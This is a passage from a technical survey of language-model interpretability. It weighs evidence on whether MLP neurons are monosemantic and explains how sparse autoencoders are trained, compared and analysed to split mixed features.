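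Cammarata also retrained the classifier with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated concepts. If a shortage of neurons were the main cause of mixing, the smallest networks should have had the strangest mixtures. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for that classifier's neurons, but an image classifier with a fixed list of categories is a much easier case than a language model.

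In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata found a single main job for about nine in ten neuron poles, though many of these also had minor uses close to the main one. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages are of poles, not neurons. If both poles of every neuron were in use and independent of each other, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

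Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one context and spreads to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last contexts would find no connection between them. On this account, the invented neuron might have begun with numbers in brackets, spread to single letters in brackets, and then to single letters after an underscore. An analyst could test this by running saved copies of the model from different stages of training. The modes should appear in that order, and the neuron in the fully trained model should still fire on in-between cases such as `(n)`.

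A chain of small steps can link almost any two contexts after the fact, so the explanation needs predictions made before anyone looks at the checkpoints, or a comparison with the chains that people can invent for random mixtures. In Gong and colleagues' work, language models found no plausible connection in most of the overlapping pairs they checked, which gives some reason for caution. However, those pairs were SAE latents, and the models saw only the latents' labels, not how the latents developed across checkpoints.

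Tigges, Cammarata and others at Goodfire followed the essay in November with a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many of the neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If weak activations contribute so little, many of the odd contexts in the lower bands of a feature's range may have little effect on the model's output.

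However, an average can hide a rare mode. If all of the damage fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by nearly three times the model's average loss. Whether the extremes include a given mode depends on how often the neuron fires. A cut-off at the 97th percentile would keep every activation of a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens, but exclude most of the weaker contexts of one that fires on 20%.

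When Tigges and colleagues clustered the subcircuits, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. They also had AI agents run experiments on the neurons and write descriptions, which a judge model then used in two tests:

- The judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the test fairly easy: in the previous section, even "academic writing" scored 97.5% for the invented feature when few of the silent passages were academic.
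- The judge predicted the activation on each token, for strong firings only. The researchers measured how much of the damage from removing a neuron these simulated activations repaired. The answer was 73% of the most that could have been repaired. If removal raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the description would restore about 0.006.

The 73% result is the more impressive of the two, since a vague description would rarely predict the right amount of activation on the right token. The judge also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This confirms that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly, but it is little evidence that they capture weaker modes, because text written only for the strongest mode could pass the test.

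Later that month, Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, reported that in the cases they sampled, a neuron's output contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against output vectors like that of the invented neuron, which promotes brackets and comparison signs together. It doesn't show that 99% of neurons fire in only one kind of context. The "John" neuron, for example, fires in more than one.

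Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons by reading each one's top-activating passages, description and J-lens readout. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. Neurons are therefore a sensible first thing to try, since they require no extra training, but a neuron can be useful even if it has more than one function.

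### Replies from other researchers

The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), is about sparsity. inneratom-ai pointed out that Goodfire's figure came from a single model, so they measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, they found how many neurons the model has to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the dense models, which have no separate experts, larger members of a family needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

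| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the proportion fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one "shared" expert, which processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the proportion kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% under a more efficient rule that ranks all the neurons together.

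These results limit how much sparsity helps someone explain a model, but they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one function. A model could need 286,000 neurons on a token, each with a perfectly clear meaning. But if even 2% to 4% of those neurons were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, every token would involve roughly 6,000 to 11,000 neurons that were not understood.

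A second finding, from mixture-of-experts models, does bear on meaning. inneratom-ai found that neurons in these models look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two of the models, they grouped the same tokens with k-means instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore seems to come from sorting the text first. If a router sent citations to the invented neuron's expert and statistics elsewhere, the neuron would look monosemantic because it would never receive a p-value. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated the check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply to that model.

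The choice of text raises a similar problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asked which documents Goodfire's results were based on, and proposed trying gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and malicious prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Researchers want to understand neurons partly to predict behaviour in unusual situations, which is where results from ordinary text may be least reliable. The post also suggests a good minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

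In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a model working near its full capacity to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would create too much noise, that error correction would probably use more resources than it saved, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. Linsefors also cites evidence from a method that breaks up a model's weights, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

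If Linsefors is right, a neuron could still activate weakly on unrelated inputs. It reads from the residual stream, so a neuron that detects citation years would respond slightly to any other feature whose direction there overlaps with the citation-year direction. The neuron would still have one function, and the unrelated weak activations would come from interference in its input. That fits the pattern Tigges and colleagues report, in which strong activations are the most important and the easiest to describe, but nobody has shown that interference is the cause.

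Others still hold the older view. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic described neurons as contributing to several features at once, in ways that depend on the context. They wrote this as part of the motivation for their study and did not present it as a finding.

Researchers quoted in the press were mostly unconvinced that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks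 Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. These are informed opinions, but none comes with new measurements. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone could label most neurons correctly and still understand very little of how they work together. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

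### Disputed facts and disputed definitions

The figures in favour of neurons sound as though they confirm one another, but each counts something different.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Poles of neurons | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons, with firings grouped by subcircuit | Most have one mode, or one that dominates |
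| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled contributions to the output | About 1% or fewer add two unrelated concepts at once |

The "John" neuron could be counted as having one function or two depending on the method, and each count could be accurate. Judged by its output, it has one function, because it adds one concept. Grouping its activations by subcircuit could give two modes, because its input probably comes from different places. An auditor reading the activating text might find two unrelated functions, or one if they noticed the name.

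Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one function depends on the threshold for weak activations, on depth, and on choices such as whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other contexts seemed unrelated until someone noticed that the next word was often "boat", which the audit tool didn't show because it used only the preceding text. In the samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. That figure would include a neuron with three related functions, so it is not the share of neurons with only one.

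Cammarata thinks that where we draw these lines matters little, and that why things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn, but the lines matter a great deal to someone building a monitor, because a Titanic monitor that flags text about steam engines raises a false alarm whether or not the two are related.

Other disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. Researchers can check whether expert neurons stay selective on tokens that the router would have sent elsewhere, whether descriptions still predict activations on unusual text, and whether the contexts of a mixed neuron appear during training in the order that recursive generalization predicts. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly. For the test to be fair, inneratom-ai will need to fix the activation threshold and the rule for grouping contexts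 before anyone reads the examples.

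## Separating the contexts with a sparse autoencoder

If the tests show that the invented neuron has three functions, an analyst will want to replace it with three features, each with its own direction and activation. The neuron's activation alone can't separate them, because a year and a statistical symbol can produce exactly the same value. The information that distinguishes the two must come from other neurons in the layer. The analyst can look for it by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which fits a dictionary of directions to the whole layer's activations. The analyst doesn't have to label the contexts or specify which ones to separate.

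### Sparse dictionary learning

Suppose we have recorded a layer's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ on a large number of tokens. We want a set of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and, for each token, a set of activations $f_i \geq 0$, such that the sum of the $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ is close to $\mathbf{x}$ and only a few of the $f_i$ are above zero. We know neither the directions nor the activations in advance. This is the sparse dictionary learning problem, and a common way to write it is

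$$\min_{\mathbf{d},\,f}\ \sum_{\mathbf{x}}\Big(\big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of activation.

The problem comes from research on vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse code for small patches of natural photographs, representing each patch as a sum of a few elements. The elements turned out to be short edges at various angles, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* points out that recovering features from superposition is the same problem, with activation vectors in place of image patches.

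Sparsity is essential because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild any vector in infinitely many ways. The triangle from earlier has the directions (0.87, 0.50) for years, (−0.87, 0.50) for symbols and (0, −1) for subscripts. These add up to zero, so increasing all three activations by the same amount doesn't change the rebuilt vector. The activations (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4) therefore all rebuild the same citation year, but only the first set is sparse.

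With more directions and dimensions, we can't find the sparsest answer by inspection. Bricken and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

### The autoencoder that approximates it

An SAE replaces the search with a single calculation. The encoder computes the latents' activations, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the original vector:

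$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_d$, takes the dot product of the result with one row of $W_e$ for each latent, adds that latent's bias from $\mathbf{b}_e$, and replaces negative numbers with zero. A negative bias works as a threshold. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its direction, which is a column of $W_d$, and adds the results to $\mathbf{b}_d$. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average over tokens of

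$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The squared error makes the latents account for the layer's activations. By itself it would accept almost any set of directions that spans the space, including the original neurons. The penalty makes activation expensive, and by itself it would silence every latent. With both, a latent fires only where it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs. (Values of $\lambda$ from different papers aren't always comparable. Bricken and colleagues, for example, average the squared error over dimensions but sum the penalty.)

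*AbsTopK* (2025) shows that this encoder amounts to one step of a standard iterative method for sparse coding. Stopping after one step makes it fast but inexact. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists this inexactness as one of several separate reasons an SAE can miss a feature, along with the wrong layer, the wrong sparsity and too little data. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak method partly because a stronger solver might extract features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

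The rows of $W_e$ can differ from the columns of $W_d$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* made them identical, on the grounds that the same direction should both detect and represent a feature. This halves memory use and did no harm in the residual stream, but it sometimes did harm on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ. When several latents had similar directions, their encoder rows tilted away from one another, which made the features easier to tell apart.

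### The triangle as an SAE sees it

Two different dictionaries can reconstruct the triangle's activations perfectly. The first has four latents along the two neuron axes, because latent activations cannot be negative and each axis needs one latent for each direction. A citation year at (0.87, 0.50) activates two of these latents, at 0.87 and 0.50, for a total of 1.37. The second dictionary has one latent in the direction of each context, so the same citation year activates a single latent at 1.

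The squared error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty distinguishes them. Symbols also have a penalty of 1.37 along the axes and 1 with their own latent, while subscripts have a penalty of 1 either way because they already lie along an axis. If the three contexts are equally common, the average penalty per token is about 1.24 with the axes and 1 with the separated dictionary. Training therefore favours the separated dictionary, even though the SAE receives no labels for citations.

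The encoder can compute these activations with the three directions as its rows and all biases at zero. It then does the same calculation as the earlier toy network, and the ReLU turns a citation year's dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 into 1, 0 and 0. Two latents now distinguish years from symbols, which the second neuron's activation did not.

This depends on the contexts not occurring on the same token. If a year and a symbol were active on the same token, the vector would be (0, 1). The penalty would be 2 with separate latents but only 1 with a latent along the vertical axis, so it would favour a latent for the combination. Years and symbols never share a token, so this doesn't affect the invented feature, but it can affect features that describe a whole passage.

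### Training a dictionary

The analyst first chooses which activations to read. To split an MLP neuron, the natural choice is the activations of its own layer after the nonlinearity, which Bricken and colleagues used. To split a residual stream direction, it is the residual stream at that point. The stream holds everything that earlier layers have added, so it may distinguish contexts that one MLP layer does not, but its latents describe the stream and not the neuron. (Transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input, are a different method.)

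The next step is to collect activations. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, which gave them 10 billion activation vectors. They shuffled these so that every batch mixed different texts. They then trained the autoencoder for a million steps on batches of 8,192, or just over 8 billion vectors. They never used a vector twice, which they believed was important.

More recent evidence suggests that repeating activations is fine once the collection is large enough. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) fixed the total amount of training and varied the number of distinct activations. The study used the residual stream of Llama-3.1 8B and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The table shows the smallest collection tested that came within half a percentage point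 of the best result, for training runs of 1.28 billion activations.

| Latents | Different activations needed | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 65% |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 68% |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 70% |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 72% |

Storing 20 million activations instead of all 1.28 billion reduces the space needed from about 10 terabytes to 164 gigabytes. Each vector from this model has 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. The number of activations needed also depends on the text. With 32,000 latents and half as much training, Python code needed 40 million and mathematical text needed 80 million.

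These figures can mislead someone trying to split a mixed feature, because explained variance mostly reflects common features. A mode that occurs on one token in 10 million would appear only twice on average in 20 million tokens, and has a 14% chance of not appearing at all. The SAE can't learn a mode that is missing from its training data, however many times the data is repeated. It is safer to count the examples of each known mode in the collection before training.

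Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis on a dictionary with eight times as many latents as neurons. As the table shows, a wider dictionary reproduces more of the activations, but it needs more data, and each doubling of its width adds less than the last. A wider dictionary may also divide what an analyst would call one concept among several latents (feature splitting).

The sparsity level, L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. Setting it too low can create latents that are themselves mixtures of features. Suppose a model has one feature for citation years and another for medical text, and most citation years in the training text come from medical papers. If the dictionary can use only one latent per token, the best single direction for a medical citation points partly along each feature. That latent will also respond to medical text without years.

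*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests a way to detect this. It trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at a range of L0 values and measured how much the latents' directions overlapped. When L0 was too low, the overlap rose sharply, and classifiers limited to a few latents performed poorly. The classifiers did best at an L0 just above the point where the overlap began to rise. The overlap was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for one SAE design and 250 to 300 for another. Koriagin and colleagues allowed only 32 latents per token, so some of their latents may well be blends, although they used a different model and the numbers don't transfer directly.

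During training, each decoder direction must have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could double every direction and halve every activation, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction also prevents this.

Some latents stop firing and then receive no training signal that could revive them. Bricken and colleagues checked for these dead latents four times during the first 100,000 steps. If a latent had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations, they pointed it at an input that the SAE was reconstructing poorly and gave it small encoder weights, so that it would fire only weakly at first and not disrupt the others. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary never fired in a test on 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

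It is hard to know when to stop training an SAE. Bricken and colleagues found no single reliable measure of quality. Dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per token sometimes scored better on an information-based measure, so they tracked the reconstruction error, the number of live latents and how often each one fired, and also read samples. Stopping too early is a risk for wide dictionaries. The explained variance of Koriagin and colleagues' largest dictionary rose from 71.1% to 72.0% when they doubled the training from 640 million activations to 1.28 billion. Someone who cares about one mixed feature can test it more directly by running examples of each mode through saved copies of the SAE, and stop training once the modes activate different latents and those latents no longer change.

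### Shrinkage, and the designs that avoid it

The penalty has a side effect. Suppose only the year latent is active and its true activation is 1. If the SAE outputs $f$ instead, the loss is

$$(1-f)^2+\lambda f$$

which is smallest at $f = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the SAE rebuilds the activation as 0.9. This is shrinkage: the SAE accepts a small error in return for a smaller penalty.

Shrinkage subtracts the same amount from every activation. If years, symbols and subscripts have true activations of 4, 2 and 1, the SAE rebuilds them as 3.9, 1.9 and 0.9, so years lose 2.5% and subscripts lose 10%. An activation below 0.1 disappears. Shrinkage therefore does the most damage to weak modes, which are also the easiest to overlook.

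Newer designs avoid this by separating the question of whether a latent should fire from the question of how strongly.

A Gated SAE uses two calculations. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a version in which both start from $t_i$, the dot product of the centred activation with latent $i$'s direction:

$$f_i=\mathbf{1}[\alpha_i t_i+\beta_i>0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i t_i+c_i)$$

The first factor is a gate that is either 0 or 1, and the second sets the strength. The penalty applies only to the value inside the gate. If it pushes that value from 1 to 0.9, the gate stays open and the latent can still output 1. A 0-or-1 gate provides no gradient for training, so the SAE must also reconstruct the activation from the values inside the gates alone, with the decoder held fixed.

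A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent during training. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes 0 and a value of 1 stays 1. The penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. It is the same for a latent active at 0.6 as for one active at 4, so it doesn't push active latents toward smaller values. The jump at the threshold has no useful gradient, so training needs an approximation with its own settings.

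TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token. This sets L0 directly, but it uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a technical term. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of two tokens with $k$ = 2, it keeps the four largest activations overall, which might be one on the comma and three on the technical term. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studied a model that designs molecules, used $k$ = 64 and batches of 512 inputs, so each batch kept 32,768 activations. After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold so that a latent's activation on one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch.

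The table compares five designs on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEBench results reported in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026). The last column measures how well an experimenter can use the latents to change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing the others.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents that ever fire | Control of single attributes |
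|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 469 | 81.6% | 74% | 0.709 |
| Gated | 409 | 87.1% | 92% | 0.764 |
| TopK | 334 | 85.9% | 87% | 0.725 |
| BatchTopK | 339 | 85.9% | 77% | 0.729 |
| JumpReLU | 305 | 85.5% | 71% | 0.737 |

The standard design explains the least despite using the most latents per token, which is the clearest result here. However, Chen and colleagues found that it learns similar latents from different random starting points more often than TopK does, and it did best in Minegishi and colleagues' test on ambiguous words. Gated SAEs gave the best control of single attributes, but they also had more active latents than the three designs below them.

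TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explain nearly the same amount of variance. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that results against JumpReLU are mixed on how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions. *Sparse but Wrong* found that JumpReLU performs better when L0 is too high, possibly because each latent can keep its own threshold near the right value. However, JumpReLU's L0 is harder to control. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, it ended up with about 100 active latents while the other two used 32. BatchTopK seems a sensible default for training a dictionary today, but because the differences are so small, choosing the right L0 probably matters more than choosing the design.

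### The two experiments of 2023

Two teams showed in 2023 that SAEs find more interpretable units in language models than the models' own axes. Both used the standard design.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained their SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. Their main comparison was the blinded rating mentioned earlier, in which a team member scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 neurons and latents on a scale up to 14. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, and the median range from a latent scored 12.

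The difference is very large, but the only rater was one of the paper's authors. The comparison also left out the 460 latents that were dead or almost never fired, about 11% of the dictionary.

A language model also tested the latents by predicting which tokens they promote. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. It also predicted activations better for latents than for neurons, but a control experiment weakens that result. The team shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained another dictionary on the shuffled model. The median latent from the shuffled model scored higher on activation prediction than the median latent from the real one, because many of the shuffled model's latents fired on a single token and were easy to describe. The real model's latents scored higher with the human rater and on the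 test of promoted tokens.

The latents also captured most of what the layer does. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues consider such percentages overestimates because they are measured against the model with the layer removed, and removing the layer is unusually damaging.

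Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and checked how the latents' directions relate to neurons. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the directions, two to ten neurons accounted for another 4%, and the remaining 92% were spread across many neurons. This is evidence that neurons aren't the basic units of a tiny model. It doesn't settle the dispute over modern models, because an SAE may spread a direction over many neurons even where a simpler description exists.

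*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* studied the residual streams of two larger models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and relied on automated scores. It compared 150 latents per layer with 150 directions of each of several other kinds: the stream's own axes, random directions, and directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The first finds the directions along which activations vary most, and the second finds directions whose readings are as independent of each other as possible. In their usual forms, neither method can return more directions than there are dimensions, so neither could find the triangle.

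The latents scored well above all of these in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage. The scoring method may partly explain this decline, since later features are often easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the labelling model didn't see.

The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The best of the five still seems mixed, since it is described as activating on the number 5 and more weakly on personal names and some nouns. The comparison used axes of the residual stream, so it provides less evidence about neurons than the Anthropic study does.

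### How far the method has scaled

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary 100 times as wide as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion weights, and that training one might cost more than training the language model itself. Researchers have since used SAEs on much larger models, and Zhang and Wang's evaluation included SAEs for models with up to 32 billion parameters. The newer dictionaries are usually narrower relative to their input activations. Koriagin and colleagues' widest, for Llama-3.1 8B, has 128,000 latents and about a billion weights. The widest dictionary of 2023 had the same number of latents, but it was 256 times as wide as its input activations, compared with 32 times for Koriagin and colleagues' dictionary.

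Some dictionaries are far bigger, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports millions of features. A dictionary's size doesn't show whether its latents match what the model uses. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that explained variance for their layer and sparsity would level off at about 76%, no matter how wide the dictionary was or how much data it had.

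### When recovery is guaranteed

Low error and sparse activations don't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features. Mathematicians can prove that an SAE finds the right features in artificial data, where they choose the features themselves. The assumptions they need for these proofs indicate where an SAE is likely to fail.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed the same triangle used here in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They proved that if features overlap only negatively and are almost always active alone, the single best SAE recovers them exactly. The SAE fails when several features are active together. If the true activations for years, symbols and subscripts are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. It misses two of the three features, even though the dictionary still has the right directions.

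A better encoder would help only a little. Since the three directions sum to zero, the vector for (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) is identical to the vector for (0.4, 0.2, 0), and a perfect solver would return the second because it is sparser. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to errors on the most mixed dimensions. This improved results in their experiments, but it can't restore information the layer has lost.

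An earlier version of the paper on taming polysemanticity, by Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), allows several features per token. It shows that the activations determine the features, apart from their order, their scale and the possibility of splitting one into several, under four conditions:

- Each token contains only a small, fixed number of features.
- When a feature is present, its activation is not tiny on average.
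- The directions of different features are almost at right angles.
- Any two features rarely occur together. With $n$ features in total, the share of one feature's tokens that also contain another must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The limit on co-occurrence is the hardest condition to satisfy. It is about 6% for 256 features and 0.1% for a million. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit. Features in real text routinely exceed it. For example, if a model has a feature for citation years and another for academic writing, nearly every token with the first also has the second. The triangle doesn't meet the condition on angles, so it depends on Cui and colleagues' result instead.

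Chen and colleagues also designed a training algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), around the idea that a latent learns a feature best when it fires about as often as the feature occurs. For a feature on 0.1% of tokens, their theory allows the latent to fire on anywhere from roughly 0.1% to 3% of tokens in a layer with enough dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nobody knows the frequencies in advance, so the algorithm covers a range of them:

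1. Divide the latents into groups, for example ten, with target firing rates that fall in equal ratios from 10% to 0.1%.
2. Train the directions on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty, and leave the biases fixed.
3. Every 50 steps, check how often each latent has been firing.
4. Lower the bias of any latent that fires more often than its target, and raise the bias of any that has almost stopped firing.

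The last step controls sparsity and revives dead latents. Because there is no penalty on activations, training also doesn't push them to shrink.

The proof covers a simplified version with one group, fixed biases, random feature directions and latents that don't influence one another. It also requires roughly a million latents per feature when each token has three features and each latent fires 1% of the time. The simulation with 256 features succeeded with only eight latents per feature, and the proof doesn't explain why so few were enough.

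A test on artificial data shows why fixed sparsity can be a problem. Chen and colleagues made half of the data points contain 3 features and the other half 20. A feature counts as recovered here if a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with $k$ = 20, but only 23.4% with $k$ = 50. GBA recovered all of them when its targets covered a wide range of firing rates, and 3.9% when they did not. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, TopK with $k$ = 50 recovered 94.5%, so allowing too many latents mostly tilted the directions slightly rather than losing the features.

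The advantage is smaller on real models. In Gemma-2-2B, GBA explained 90.2% of the variance with an L0 of 309, more than any design in the table above, and 97% of its latents fired. But it controlled single attributes no better than JumpReLU, scoring 0.737. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 66,000 latents trained from different random starting points. Only 0.37% of GBA's latents, or about 240, had a close match in another run, compared with 0.32% for TopK. If both runs had recovered the model's features, far more should have matched. Too little training may be part of the reason. These dictionaries were trained on about 100 million tokens, and Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries of similar width were still improving well beyond that.

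Even where the proof applies, it shows only that every feature has a matching latent. A dictionary with many more latents than features could meet this condition and still contain latents that match no feature, such as ones that respond to citation years, p-values and subscripts alike.

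## Handling dictionary features that are still mixed

Suppose an analyst trains a dictionary to split the invented neuron, and one of the new latents also fires on citation years, statistical symbols and subscripts. The analyst has to find out why the latent is mixed before training a wider dictionary. A wider dictionary may work, but it can also make things worse, because some of the distortions in dictionaries grow with their width.

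The analyst can first check whether the layer's activations indicate which mode is present, since otherwise no dictionary can help. This can be done by training a simple linear classifier on the activations to distinguish labelled examples of the three modes. If the classifier does no better than chance, the analyst can try a different layer next.

### Too few latents

When a dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, some features must share a latent or be left out. Suppose only one latent is left for the three invented modes. Each mode has a direction of length 1, and any two directions have a dot product of 0.3, a small overlap that related features often have. A latent that points at years reproduces years exactly but captures only 9% of the squared length of the other two, so one token of each kind gives a total squared error of 1.82. A latent that points midway between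 the three captures 53% of each, for a total of 1.40. The mixed latent therefore gives a lower training loss unless the sparsity penalty is strong enough to outweigh the difference. If the three directions were at right angles, the totals would be equal, so sharing reduces the error here because the directions overlap.

Training a larger dictionary can split a mixed latent into more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, and they observed it across dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same one-layer model. In the smallest, one latent fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes words that suit almost any branch of mathematics, such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The largest has more specialised versions, including one for machine learning that promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra that promotes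 "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory that promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Because these latents promote different words, the split reflects a distinction the model uses.

Splitting can also uncover distinctions that nobody was looking for. The smallest dictionary has one latent for base64 and the middle one has three. One of the three responds more to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

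Some latents in a small dictionary look monosemantic but aren't. Bricken and colleagues found latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This was odd, because the model could make predictions from a single token without using its MLP layer. In wider dictionaries, they found that the small one had merged many latents for "P", each of which fires in different contexts and affects the output differently. Latents can also merge as the dictionary gets wider, so wider dictionaries don't simply subdivide narrower ones.

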